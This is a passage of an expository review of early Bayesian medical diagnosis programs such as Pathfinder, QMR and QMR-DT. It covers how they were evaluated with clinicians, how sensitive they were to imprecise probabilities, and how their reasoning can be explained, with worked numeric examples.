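In four of the 15 cases, Pathfinder's developers could trace the difference to particular probabilities but could not determine why one version's probabilities were better. They had built both versions, knew exactly what had changed, and could ask the expert. A clinician with only the finished network would have had much less information.

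Their method would also have missed a mistake that affected both versions equally, because they examined cases in which the versions differed. They used Nathwani's ratings to decide where to look, and they did not trace the other 38 cases.

### Intellipath

In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling Intellipath, which combined Pathfinder's lymph-node program with reference texts, a tool for writing reports and a videodisc of microscope images. Users unsure about a feature could compare the slide with typical and unusual examples. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using Intellipath, and the team had built similar systems for other tissues, including breast, skin and bone.

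Heckerman and Nathwani write in *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II* that similarity networks and partitions made Pathfinder practical to build. The team then combined the latest version of Pathfinder with Intellipath for clinical trials. They planned to measure separately whether the combined system helped pathologists recognise features and whether it helped them combine the evidence. They also wanted to know whether pathologists could tell when they needed help.

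A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes the plan as a randomised trial at several centres, with general pathologists as users. The publications it lists include *Evaluation of an expert system on lymph node pathology* (Nathwani, Clarke, Lincoln and colleagues, 1997).

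## Did the programs help doctors diagnose, and did doctors catch their errors?

The Pathfinder study measured how closely the program agreed with the expert who had supplied its numbers. A practising doctor would rather know whether she diagnoses more patients correctly with such a program than without it, and only a study in which doctors use the program can answer that. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) point out in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* that most researchers had tested the accuracy of the program alone.

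### QMR-DT against QMR

In the second part of their 1991 paper, Shwe and colleagues compared QMR-DT with QMR on teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*. A specialist had written each case, and the editors had checked it. Both programs covered the diagnosis in 41 cases, but the team excluded three because the patient had several diseases. They used the first 15 remaining cases while developing their algorithms and kept the other 23 for the test.

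The researchers gave the programs only what a doctor would typically know after a first examination and some initial tests, an average of 18 positive and 20 negative findings per patient. They left out anything the case's author had not marked as useful for diagnosis or treatment. This made the cases easier than real ones, because a doctor with a new patient has to work out which complaints matter.

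The team translated each case into QMR's vocabulary and then into the older, smaller INTERNIST-1 vocabulary that QMR-DT uses. For example, QMR had a term for a brain scan showing an enlarged sella turcica, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland. INTERNIST-1 did not, so the team entered the finding in QMR-DT as an enlargement on a skull X-ray. The larger vocabulary gave QMR a small advantage unrelated to its scoring.

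The table shows how often each program ranked the right diagnosis near the top. The last column gives the results of a much simpler calculation, which applies Bayes' rule to QMR-DT's numbers but assumes the patient has exactly one disease.

| Right diagnosis ranked | QMR | QMR-DT | One-disease Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| In the top 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
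| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| Time per case | 5 to 20 seconds | 94 minutes (average) | 3 seconds (average) |

(The paper's own list of ranks for each case gives QMR 20 top-five places instead of 21. The other totals match.)

The difference between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant. Shwe and colleagues reasonably concluded that the two were comparable on cases of this difficulty, although a test on 23 cases could easily miss a real difference. Their main achievement was to turn a large scoring system into a probability model without losing much accuracy, but they did not show that the probability model was more accurate.

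Ranks can also make a useful answer look like a failure. One patient had coeliac disease, which damages the bowel so that it absorbs food poorly. QMR did not list coeliac disease, and QMR-DT ranked it 103rd. But both programs put malabsorption, the general name for this problem, at the top. A doctor who saw that would probably have tested for coeliac disease next.

The comparison used ranks because QMR doesn't produce probabilities, so it could not test whether QMR-DT's probabilities were accurate, for example whether about 80 percent of the diseases it assigned an 80 percent probability were present. A hospital would need to know this before acting on the probabilities.

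### Why single-disease cases were a poor test

The one-disease calculation did about as well as QMR-DT and was nearly 2,000 times faster. But every patient in the test had only one disease, which is the simpler method's main assumption, so the result doesn't show that the extra computation is useless. Shwe and colleagues explain that allowing for several diseases could only give QMR-DT more ways to go wrong on these cases.

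An invented patient with two diseases and ten positive findings shows what the test left out. Disease A causes five of the findings and disease B causes the other five, all with link strengths of 0.80. Disease C can cause all ten, but only with link strengths of 0.20. Each disease has a prior probability of one in 1,000, and each finding has a leak probability of 0.01.

A method that assumes the patient has only one disease would suggest C. A explains half of her findings well, but the rest would have to come from causes outside the network (the "leaks"), which is so improbable that C is about 4,600 times as likely as A. QMR-DT allows for more than one disease, so it would correctly suggest A and B. Together they explain all her findings, and the pair is about 700 times as likely as C alone, even though having both is rare.

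Shwe and colleagues planned a later study of patients with several diseases. Heckerman and Shwe compared models on 20 harder cases and found that the noisy-OR model agreed best with the final diagnoses. That comparison is better evidence for QMR-DT's approach than the 23 teaching cases.

### Harder cases and real patients

In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994), Berner, Webster and colleagues tested QMR and three other commercial programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and so did the experts. No program did best on every measure. QMR placed the correct diagnosis in its top five in 35 percent of these cases, compared with 91 percent of the teaching cases.

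QMR did about as well on hospital patients in Calgary. Two doctors who knew the program, but were not experts in it, entered the findings of 154 patients admitted with an undiagnosed illness. They did not know the final diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was in QMR's top five for 40 percent of patients when the first doctor entered the findings and 36 percent when the second did.

Gaps in the knowledge base explain only a little of the difference from the teaching cases. QMR had no profile for the diseases of 17 of the Calgary patients, but leaving them out raises its success rate only to 45 and 41 percent. The findings the doctors entered probably explain more. They entered what an internist would have known when the patient was first referred, and no case author had marked the useful parts. When a user entered everything that doctors had eventually learned about 27 patients from published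 case conferences, QMR's top five included the correct diagnosis for 93 percent of them, but a doctor is much less likely to need its help by that stage.

A long list is also hard to use. One woman in Calgary had fever, nausea, headache and pain in the lower abdomen because of an abscess around a fallopian tube and ovary. QMR listed more than 200 possible diagnoses and ranked the abscess 156th, and a doctor could not have investigated the 155 diseases above it.

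### Would another doctor enter the same findings?

Anyone who checks a program's output also has to check what the user typed in, because the user decides which details of a case to include and which of several thousand terms fits each one. In *User Variability in Abstracting and Entering Printed Case Histories* (Bankowitz, Blumenfeld and colleagues, 1987), six physicians familiar with QMR entered the same nine case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the researchers compared their choices with an expert's.

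These choices can change a diagnosis even when the network and the calculation are perfect. Take the earlier example of diseases A and B, in which a patient definitely has the first finding. Suppose her notes describe the second finding vaguely. Three doctors might reasonably enter it in three ways:

| Second finding entered as | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|
| Positive | 49 percent |
| Not mentioned | 21 percent |
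| Negative | 13 percent |

A reviewer who reran the calculation would confirm all three answers, so she would have to go back to the notes or the patient to find out which one applies.

Shwe and colleagues, citing Bankowitz's work, warn that the person who writes or abstracts a case may bias the evidence. To limit this bias, they followed a standard procedure and had one reviewer translate each case. This makes the entries more consistent, but it doesn't show how much a second reviewer's entries would have changed the ranks.

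The two Calgary doctors had similar success rates with QMR, and the difference was not significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the totals don't show whether they succeeded on the same patients. If each doctor found a diagnosis that the other missed, the two cases would cancel out in the totals.

Data entry is still a problem for newer programs. In *Evaluating the Prototype of a Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care*, general practitioners (GPs) could not find some symptoms, drugs and examination findings in the program's menus. Some typed them into a "Notes" box, which the program ignores when it searches for a diagnosis. One GP planned to record daytime tiredness, nightmares and several weeks of weight loss there. The GPs also could not find laboratory tests by their usual abbreviations, such as TSH for a thyroid test.

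The missing notes are a particularly hard error to catch, because a doctor who looks back at her own record will see the weight loss and may assume that the program used it. A simple remedy would be to print, next to the diagnosis, the findings that the program used.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

In 1990 Miller and Fred Masarie, who had programmed much of QMR together, published an article on the demise of what they called the "Greek Oracle" model. In this model, the doctor enters the patient's findings and waits for the program to give a diagnosis, much as INTERNIST-1's users did. Miller and Masarie wanted the doctor to stay in charge and use the program as a set of tools.

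In his history of the project, Miller argues that diagnosis is more than matching a list of findings to a disease. A doctor learns how the illness began, how it has affected the patient's life and what the patient makes of it. She gathers this over days or weeks, deciding at each point what to ask or test next, and sometimes tries a treatment to see whether the patient improves. Programs have no terms for much of this, so the doctor always knows things about the patient that the program does not.

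A good test should therefore compare doctors with and without the program. Miller accepts that developers should first try a program on artificial or past cases, since a bad one could harm patients. But he thinks only use in actual care can show whether the advice is worth a busy doctor's time. QMR's developers had field-tested it as a consultation service by 1989, and Shwe and colleagues hoped someone would eventually test QMR-DT the same way.

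By this standard, the 23-case comparison treated both programs as oracles. Shwe and colleagues entered each patient's findings once and recorded the resulting list. They did not use QMR's prompts for more information, although its developers had told them that answering the prompts could improve its accuracy, even if every answer was negative.

A doctor in charge of a program also needs to know what it can do. Miller's team gave free copies of QMR to physicians who took a tutorial lasting three half-days at meetings of the American College of Physicians. Many expected functions that QMR didn't have and had not imagined some that it did. Even very capable doctors needed more than a one-hour lecture with a demonstration. They had to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that sales of QMR later faltered because buyers did not get this kind of training.

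The argument against treating the program as an oracle is convincing as a description of what doctors do, but it assumes that they will recognise bad suggestions. Being able to steer the program makes little difference if a doctor believes whatever is at the top of its list. Experiments can test whether doctors do reject bad advice.

### What happened when doctors consulted a program

The study of QMR and ILIAD by Friedman and colleagues comes closest to an answer. They recruited 216 people at three American medical centres that had developed neither program. A third were experienced internists, a third senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and a third final-year medical students. Each worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients, out of a set of 36. They listed their possible diagnoses for each case, then consulted one of the two programs and made a new list.

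One participant's data were lost, which left 1,935 pairs of lists. The published totals imply the following:

| | Right diagnosis on the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the first list** | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| **Not on the first list** | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| **Total** | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The right diagnosis was on 39.5 percent of the lists before the consultation and 45.4 percent afterwards. This improvement was real but modest. For every two cases in which a participant gained the right diagnosis, there was one in which a participant lost it.

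Participants dropped a correct initial diagnosis 15 percent of the time, and found the correct one 20 percent of the time when they had started without it. Gains outnumbered losses mainly because the cases were hard and most participants started without the right diagnosis. If the same rates applied to 100 easier cases, of which doctors get 80 right on their own, they would lose about 12 correct diagnoses and gain about 4. The rates would probably be different for easier cases, since doctors would be more confident and the programs might do better too. Even so, a program that helps with puzzling patients may do harm if doctors consult it about everyone.

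The programs may not have caused all of these changes. Every participant worked through each case first alone and then with a program, and no comparison group reconsidered the cases without one. Some participants might have added or dropped the right diagnosis just by thinking about the case again.

Students' lists improved more than those of residents and experienced doctors. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the programs may be useful for teaching. The result also raises a slight concern about Miller and Masarie's argument, because students are the users least able to judge a program's advice, though they may have improved most simply because they had more to learn.

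### Did probabilities help?

ILIAD uses Bayes' rule and shows an estimated probability for each diagnosis, while QMR shows only a score. This difference matters for QMR-DT because Shwe and colleagues had expected a probability to mean more to a doctor than a score.

Participants nevertheless improved more with QMR. Friedman and colleagues graded the quality of each list and found an improvement of 0.45 standard deviations with QMR and 0.20 with ILIAD, a statistically significant difference. The two programs also had different disease profiles, vocabularies and tools, and ILIAD covered 920 diseases while QMR covered 623, so the result doesn't show that scores are better than probabilities. Still, a program that gives doctors probabilities won't necessarily help them more than one that gives them scores.

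Doctors may still prefer percentages. The GPs who tried the recent primary-care program liked seeing its results that way, and one said the format was familiar from a consumer health app. But doctors can like percentages without knowing the assumptions behind them, and a GP who forgets that the program ignored her notes may trust a precise figure more than she should.

### Did doctors notice bad advice?

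Some of the 117 lost diagnoses were probably cases in which a program's advice led someone away from the right answer. The totals don't show how many, because they don't include what the program displayed in each case. A participant may have dropped a diagnosis that the program had ranked highly, or one that it had never listed. The totals also don't include the times when a program gave bad advice and the participant rightly ignored it, which would be the best evidence that doctors catch errors. Some of the 647 cases in which participants kept the right diagnosis may be of this kind.

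Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, looked more directly at the quality of the advice. They had 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, use QMR to help diagnose written cases. The researchers had sorted the cases by difficulty and by how good QMR's information about them could be. The physicians did significantly better on the easier cases and on those for which QMR could provide better information.

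This suggests that the physicians used the information from QMR, but it doesn't show whether bad information misled them. A doctor who recognizes a poor list and ignores it can rely only on her own knowledge, so she will also do worse than a doctor with a good list. Researchers would have to compare doctors who received poor lists with doctors who received none to find out whether the lists misled them.

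A test can't show whether doctors catch a program's errors if the program is always right. At Massachusetts General Hospital, 20 first-year residents diagnosed three patients before and after seeing a program's list of possible diseases, and many changed their leading diagnosis. The correct disease was at the top of all three lists, so a resident who copied the first entry would have reached the same diagnosis as one who weighed the evidence carefully.

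Doctors can easily catch some errors. One Calgary patient, a man with several complications of diabetes, had developed arthritis, fever, night sweats and increasing drowsiness. QMR suggested 85 diseases, but not the bacterial infection in his blood and joints. A clinician at the bedside would have suspected a serious infection at once. A wrong but plausible diagnosis at the top of the list is harder to reject, particularly for a doctor who consulted the program because she had no good idea of her own.

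## How much do wrong numbers change the diagnosis?

At one minute per link, a reviewer would need about 17 working weeks to check QMR-DT's link strengths. She can skip most of them and check only that the right diseases, findings and arrows are there if rough numbers give nearly the same diagnosis as accurate ones. But if small errors can change the diagnosis, she has to check every value or find out which ones matter. Henrion suggested in 1987 that sensitivity analysis, changing a number to see how much the answer changes, could show builders where rough estimates are enough.

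### Equal priors and equal leaks

Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) tested this on QMR-DT in the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. They reran their 23 teaching cases with every disease's prior set to one in 1,000. In a separate test, they kept the original priors and set every finding's leak probability to one in 100,000.

| Right diagnosis ranked | Original numbers | Equal priors | Equal leaks |
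|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 23 | 10 | 12 |
| In the top 5 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| In the top 10 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| In the top 20 | 20 | 21 | 16 |
| Below 100th | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Giving every disease the same prior made no significant difference to the diagnoses, although it raised the starting probability of the rarest disease 50-fold and cut that of the most common 20-fold. Middleton and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The patients' findings may have outweighed the priors, the original priors may have been inaccurate, or diseases may not be as common or rare in teaching cases as they are in hospitals. A reviewer could skip the priors only if the first reason is right, and the test can't show which reason is right.

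The totals also hide large changes for individual patients. With equal priors, coeliac disease rose from 103rd to 4th in one case, and sarcoidosis fell from 24th to 166th in another.

Setting all the leaks to the same value made the ranks significantly worse. Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, fell from 1st to 352nd, and spasm of the oesophagus fell from 4th to 445th. The leaks mattered most in this test, but their original values had the weakest support because they relied on one physician's judgements about 44 findings.

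However, the team made the leaks smaller on average as well as equal. They set each leak to one in 100,000 because they thought a leak should generally be lower than the prior of the rarest disease. The median of the original leaks was about 19 times as high, and the mean about 180 times. They acknowledge that using the mean or the median might have led to different ranks.

The low value has an enormous effect on common findings. A fast heartbeat originally had a leak of 0.153. With that leak, a fast heartbeat gives a disease with a link strength of 0.50 to it an advantage of about 4 to 1 over a disease with no link. With the equal leak, the advantage is 50,000 to 1, so a disease that explains the heartbeat can easily rank above the correct one. The test therefore shows that leaks can seriously distort the diagnosis when they are far too low, but not that they need to be precise.

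### Three ways to combine the same numbers

Heckerman and Shwe compared the noisy-OR with two simpler models, using the same priors, link strengths and leaks in all three. The comparison therefore tested sensitivity to the models' assumptions rather than to their numbers.

In the earlier example of a patient with two positive findings, disease A has a prior of 1 percent and link strengths of 0.80 and 0.50. Disease B has a prior of 10 percent and a link strength of 0.20 to each finding. Each finding has a leak of 0.01.

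| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | 49 percent | 56 percent |
| Simple Bayes (exactly one disease) | 48 percent | 52 percent |
| Multimembership Bayes (each disease separately) | 83 percent | 95 percent |

The multimembership model's figures are so high because it has no explaining away. Simple Bayes requires the disease probabilities to add up to 100 percent. This does little harm here, but it means that when a patient has four diseases, the model cannot give each a high probability.

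The noisy-OR agreed best with the final diagnoses overall, but Heckerman and Shwe found that simple Bayes did better in some of the nine cases (out of 20) in which the patient had only one disease. The noisy-OR's posteriors were estimates from a simulation that took up to three hours per case, while the other two models needed less than a second.

This supports choosing the noisy-OR, despite the extra computing, for a hospital whose patients often have several diseases. It also suggests that a reviewer should find out how a program combines its numbers before spending weeks checking them.

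### Random errors in a liver network

The most extensive tests of the numbers used the liver network that the QMR-DT project built later. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) measured how four changes affected the network's diagnoses. Performance fell only modestly when they converted frequency ratings to probabilities in very different ways, added large random errors, or included patients with diseases outside the network. Replacing grades of severity with present or absent had no significant effect.

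The companion paper *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996, reissued 2013) describes the random errors in detail. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues took three parts of the network, with two, three and four diseases and up to 245 nodes. They generated artificial patients from the full network and revealed each patient's findings in five stages, from the first complaints to biopsies.

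They then added an error to the logarithm of the odds of each probability, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

log₁₀[p′/(1 − p′)] = log₁₀[p/(1 − p)] + e

Here p is the original probability, p′ is the altered one, and e is a random error, drawn separately for each probability, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. An error of size 1 multiplies or divides the odds by ten, depending on its sign, so the errors were very large. The table shows how an error of one standard deviation changes a link strength of 0.80. About a third of the errors were larger than that.

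| σ | Error downwards | Error upwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.9998 |

For each value of σ, they made thirty altered versions of each network, ten with errors only in the links, ten only in the leaks and ten only in the priors. They measured performance as the average probability that a network gave to a disease in patients who had it, and to its absence in patients who didn't. Without errors, the average was 0.73 for diseases that were present and 0.97 for those that were absent.

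Performance fell as the errors grew, but surprisingly little. Errors in the links did the most harm, and errors in the leaks and priors caused a sharp decline only when σ was 3. The teaching cases had suggested the opposite about leaks. The results may differ because random errors raise some leaks and lower others, whereas the earlier test lowered nearly all the large ones.

Errors in link strengths mainly made the networks miss diseases. If a finding has a leak of 0.01 and a link strength of 0.80, observing it multiplies the odds of the disease by about 80. Raising the link strength to 0.998 increases this only to 100, because a link strength can't exceed 1, while lowering it to 0.04 reduces it to 5. If the two errors are equally common, the average multiplier (geometric mean) is about 22.

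Henrion and colleagues concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and relationships matters much more than measuring the strengths of those relationships precisely. If this is true of QMR-DT, a reviewer would not need most of the 17 weeks.

### Why the average held up

Part of the explanation is that many posteriors were already close to 0 or 1. If a disease has a posterior of 99.9 percent, an error that divides its odds by ten still leaves it at 99 percent. The same error reduces a posterior of 70 percent to 19 percent. Wrong numbers are therefore unlikely to change the diagnosis much for a patient with a clear biopsy result. They matter more when the diagnosis is uncertain, which is also when a doctor is more likely to use the program.

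The measure also misses errors that cancel out. Suppose 70 of 100 patients with the same findings have a disease. One program gives them all a probability of 70 percent. Another gives half of them, chosen at random, 100 percent and the other half 40 percent. Both programs give the truth an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. (The example comes from Henrion and colleagues, who give the total as 0.56.) They argue that such errors should not concern us, because the second program does worse on some patients and better on others.

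But these errors matter if a doctor uses the probability to choose a treatment. Suppose she treats everyone whose probability of having the disease is above 50 percent. With the first program, she treats all 100 patients, 30 of them unnecessarily. With the second, she treats 50, 15 of them unnecessarily, and fails to treat 35 others who have the disease. Her mistakes rise from 30 to 50, while the average stays at 0.58.

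This undermines the paper's claim that decisions will be at least as robust as diagnoses. The claim may hold when errors barely change each patient's posterior, but an unchanged average doesn't show that the individual posteriors barely changed.

Henrion and colleagues also acknowledge that a program can score better on their measure by departing from the correct probabilities. In the same example, a program that always answered "100 percent" would score 0.70, better than the 0.58 for the correct answer.

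### Tests on real patients

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024) repeated the experiment in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*. They used Hepar II, a network for 11 liver diseases, and the records of 699 patients. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added errors, probably because the diseases had low priors and random errors tend to raise low numbers. In individual patients, however, the errors changed which diagnosis came first.

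They then counted how often the top diagnosis was right in Hepar II and in seven smaller networks built from public medical datasets. Accuracy fell in all eight as the errors grew, but errors with σ below about 0.2 made little difference. In Hepar II, errors in the probabilities for laboratory tests reduced accuracy most, because these tests carry the most diagnostic information.

An error of 0.2 in base-10 log-odds changes a link strength of 0.80 to about 0.72 or 0.86. QMR-DT's five levels produce some errors of about this size and others that are much larger. If 65 percent of patients have a finding, storing the figure as 0.80 is an error of 0.33. If one patient in 1,000 has it, storing the figure as 0.025 is an error of 1.4. Somewhat reassuringly, an earlier study by Oniśko and Druzdzel found that progressively rounding the numbers, instead of adding random errors, had a minimal effect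 on accuracy.

Wrong numbers may matter more in other networks. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems and found some of them more sensitive than researchers had believed. They also criticised the average posterior as a measure and proposed looking at the order of the most probable causes.

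There is more agreement that a reviewer should start with the structure. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024) removed nodes and arrows from eight medical networks. Most performed almost as well after a few removals, but much worse after many. They scored a network for monitoring babies before birth on how well it recognised normal cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing the most informative 20 percent of its nodes reduced the score from 0.94 to 0.83, and removing 40 percent reduced it to 0.64.

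They advise builders to concentrate on the structure and worry less about precise numbers. Their experiment may understate the harm a missing arrow does in a network built by hand. After removing each arrow, they recalculated the remaining numbers from the patient records, which can partly compensate for the loss. Nobody had recalculated QMR-DT's numbers to compensate for its missing arrow from thyroid cancer to raised T3.

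### Errors in the same direction

Errors in a network's probabilities partly cancel when they are independent, but they compound when they all go in the same direction. Suppose a patient has 16 findings that are independent given the disease, and each finding's effect on the odds is wrong by a factor of two. If each effect is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the final odds will typically be wrong by a factor of about 16. If all 16 are too high, the final odds are too high by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536.

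QMR-DT has several possible sources of error that would each affect many numbers at once. All the links with a frequency of 1 have the same strength, which depends on how Miller interpreted one phrase. The leak probabilities are all too low because their formula ignores diseases outside the network.

A shared error can change the probabilities without changing the ranking. Suppose diseases A and B each affect one patient in 10,000 and can each cause the same four findings. A has a link strength of 0.20 to every finding, and B has 0.10. A patient has all four findings. The leaks should be 0.02, but the network sets them to 0.01.

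| | Correct leaks (0.02) | Leaks too low (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 55 percent | 89 percent |
| Probability of B | 5 percent | 7 percent |

A is first and B is second either way, so a test that compares only ranks would not detect the error. But a doctor who would start a risky treatment at 80 percent and order another test at 55 percent would make the wrong choice. Middleton and colleagues compared only ranks when they tested QMR-DT's accuracy on the teaching cases, including the versions with equal priors and equal leaks.

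The research on shared errors is more encouraging than this example, though it is limited. Pradhan and colleagues' different conversions changed many links at once and reduced performance only modestly, but the study reported performance as an average. Oniśko and Druzdzel imitated overconfident experts by moving some probability from the least probable outcome in each set to the most probable one. This barely reduced the number of correct diagnoses. The opposite change, which imitated underconfident experts, did more harm than random errors.

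The comparison is not quite fair to cautious experts. With two outcomes at 80 and 20 percent, an overconfident error of 1 gives 98 and 2 percent, so the evidence still points the same way. An underconfident error of 1 gives 29 and 71 percent, which reverses the direction of the evidence, whereas a cautious expert would be more likely to say 60 and 40. Counting correct top diagnoses also can't show whether overconfident numbers made the final probabilities too high.

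### When one number matters

Even if a network tolerates errors in most of its numbers, one of them may be critical for a particular patient. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, report that analyses of real networks have found posteriors that are extremely sensitive to individual numbers. If x is one of the stored probabilities and everything else stays fixed, a posterior always has the form

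posterior = (c₁x + c₂) / (c₃x + c₄)

where the four constants depend on the other numbers and the patient's findings. A program can therefore plot how the posterior changes with x after only a few calculations.

One example is a small invented network in which a brain tumour or raised calcium can cause a coma. A patient has raised calcium but is not in a coma. The network puts the probability of coma at 0.80 for someone with raised calcium and no tumour, which gives her a 13 percent chance of a tumour. If the right figure is 0.65, her chance is 8 percent. If it is 0.95, her chance is 36 percent, because a patient with raised calcium and no tumour would then almost certainly be in a coma. An error of 0.15 therefore matters much more when the network's figure is too low than when it is too high.

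Testing one number at a time can miss errors that are harmless separately but not together. Van der Gaag and colleagues point out that systematically varying many numbers together takes too long and gives results that are hard to interpret. Adding random errors to all the numbers at once avoids both problems, but it doesn't show which number changed the diagnosis.

The random-error experiments could not test for false zeros. The logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity, so adding an error to it changes nothing, and no finite error can turn a nonzero probability into zero. Every altered liver network therefore allowed all the diseases that the original allowed.

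A false zero can also have almost no effect on an average. When QMR-DT gave men a prior of zero for primary aldosteronism, it could never diagnose the disease in a man, but every other patient's diagnosis was nearly unaffected. Rounding can also create false zeros. Half of QMR-DT's leak probabilities are below about 0.0002 and would become zero if rounded to three decimal places. The program could then rule out the correct diagnosis because of a single finding that the diagnosis didn't explain.

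## Can a clinician trace why the network reached its conclusion?

When a diagnosis surprises a doctor, she wants to know which of the patient's findings led to it. In QMR-DT, she can't find out by reading the disease's profile, because a finding can sharply lower the probability of a disease it has no link to.

### A finding with no link to the disease

Suppose disease A affects 2 percent of patients and disease B affects 1 percent. Each causes finding f with a link strength of 0.80. Only B causes finding g, also with a strength of 0.80. Both findings have a leak of 0.001. Among a million patients, the noisy-OR implies these numbers:

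| Diseases present | Patients | With f | With f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 970,200 | 970 | 1 |
| A only | 19,800 | 15,844 | 16 |
| B only | 9,800 | 7,842 | 6,275 |
| Both | 200 | 192 | 154 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **24,848** | **6,446** |

A patient with f has a 65 percent probability of having A (16,036/24,848). If she also has g, the probability falls to 2.6 percent (170/6,446), barely above the 2 percent it was before either finding. Finding g is strong evidence for B, and B accounts for f, so f is no longer much of a reason to suspect A.

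A doctor who looks up A's profile will find f, with a strength of 0.80, and no mention of g, so everything she reads there supports A. To see why A became improbable, she has to look up the other causes of f, find B, and notice g on B's profile. She also has to know that the effect of g on A depends on f. In a patient known only to have g, the probability of A stays at exactly 2 percent.

Henrion and Druzdzel (1990, reissued 2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, worked out when explaining away occurs. Two independent causes compete to explain an observed effect if

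P(f | both) × P(f | neither) < P(f | A only) × P(f | B only)

In the example, the left side is 0.96 × 0.001 and the right side is 0.80 × 0.80. The noisy-OR always meets this condition, so in QMR-DT any two diseases are competing explanations for every positive finding they can both cause. The opposite happens when two causes must act together. Smoke, for example, may come from a fire that needs both flammable material and a spark, so finding the material makes a spark more likely.

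The competition can also pass through several steps. In one of Henrion and Druzdzel's examples, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either from a cold or from an allergy to cats. He sees paw prints, which suggest a cat, and then hears a dog, which could have left the prints. With their probabilities, his chance of having a cold is 52 percent after the sneeze and about 27 percent after the paw prints, then rises to 44 percent after the barking, even though no arrow joins barking and a cold.

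Patients in QMR-DT's teaching cases had 18 positive findings on average. Each finding has about ten arrows pointing to it, so a doctor would have to consider about 180 links before looking at the profiles of the competing diseases. If finding g has ten possible causes, and each could share any of the other 17 findings with disease A, up to 170 routes lead from g to A through only one other disease. How much each route matters depends on how well other diseases explain the same findings. Nobody could follow all this by reading the network, so a program has to choose what to show.

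### Adding up the evidence

One approach is to give each finding a weight. When a program compares two diseases, the weight of a finding is

weight = log₁₀ [P(finding | D₁, earlier findings) / P(finding | D₂, earlier findings)]

Lacave and Díez explain that Pathfinder drew weights as bars to compare two diseases. A weight of 1 multiplies the odds of the first disease against the second by ten, and a weight of −1 divides them by ten.

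Heckerman and colleagues show the display for monocytoid cells when the two leading diagnoses are early AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of the follicles. The display has a bar for each result the pathologist might report. If the cells are absent, hyperplasia becomes slightly more likely relative to AIDS, and if they are present or prominent, hyperplasia becomes much less likely. Before she looks for the cells, the pathologist can see why they are worth checking for.

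A doctor can check the whole calculation on paper if the weights of the findings can be added together. The final log-odds between two diseases are then the prior log-odds plus the weight of each finding. This works for any two diseases as long as the patient has exactly one disease and the findings are independent given that disease. Pathfinder 1 assumed both. In Pathfinder 2, some findings depend on others even given the disease, so a finding's weight can change with what the user has already reported.

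In QMR-DT, a doctor would want to compare A with "not A", and here the weights depend on the order of the findings:

| Order of entry | Weight of f for A | Weight of g for A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, then g | +1.95 | −1.83 | +0.12 |
| g, then f | +0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |

The total is the same, but f looks like powerful evidence in one order and almost worthless in the other. This happens because "not A" at first covers mostly people with neither disease but, once g is known, covers mostly people with B. Lacave and Díez point out the same problem in a method by Madigan and colleagues, which lists the weight of every finding on a balance sheet. Two doctors who entered the same findings in different orders would get the same diagnosis with different explanations.

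The weights do add up in QMR-DT if the program compares two complete sets of diseases, because the findings are independent once every disease is specified as present or absent. When "A and nothing else" is compared with "B and nothing else", the priors favour A by about two to one, a weight of +0.31. Finding f has a weight of zero, since both diseases cause it equally often, and g has a weight of −2.90. The total is −2.60, or about 400 to 1 in favour of B.

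A doctor can follow this comparison even with 18 findings and 534 diseases. It uses only the stored numbers, so it is exact even when the program can only estimate the posteriors. But someone has to choose which two sets to compare, and the comparison doesn't give the probability of either one.

A shorter list of diseases also helps. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani report in *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (1989) that users found early versions of Pathfinder confusing because it always worked with the finest distinctions available. Pathologists preferred to think about groups of similar diseases first, so the team let them choose how to group the list.

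A drawback of grouping is that weights for groups can't be added together, even when weights for single diseases can. Suppose a group contains two equally likely diseases, and two findings each occur in 90 percent of patients with the first disease and 10 percent of those with the second. Each finding then occurs in 50 percent of the group. But a patient with the first finding probably has the first disease, so her chance of having the second finding is 82 percent.

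### Taking findings away

Henri Suermondt's program INSITE asks what the posterior would have been without a particular finding. It calculates the posterior with all the findings, removes one, calculates it again, and measures the difference by cross-entropy:

impact = Σ P(state | all findings) × ln [P(state | all findings) / P(state | all findings but one)]

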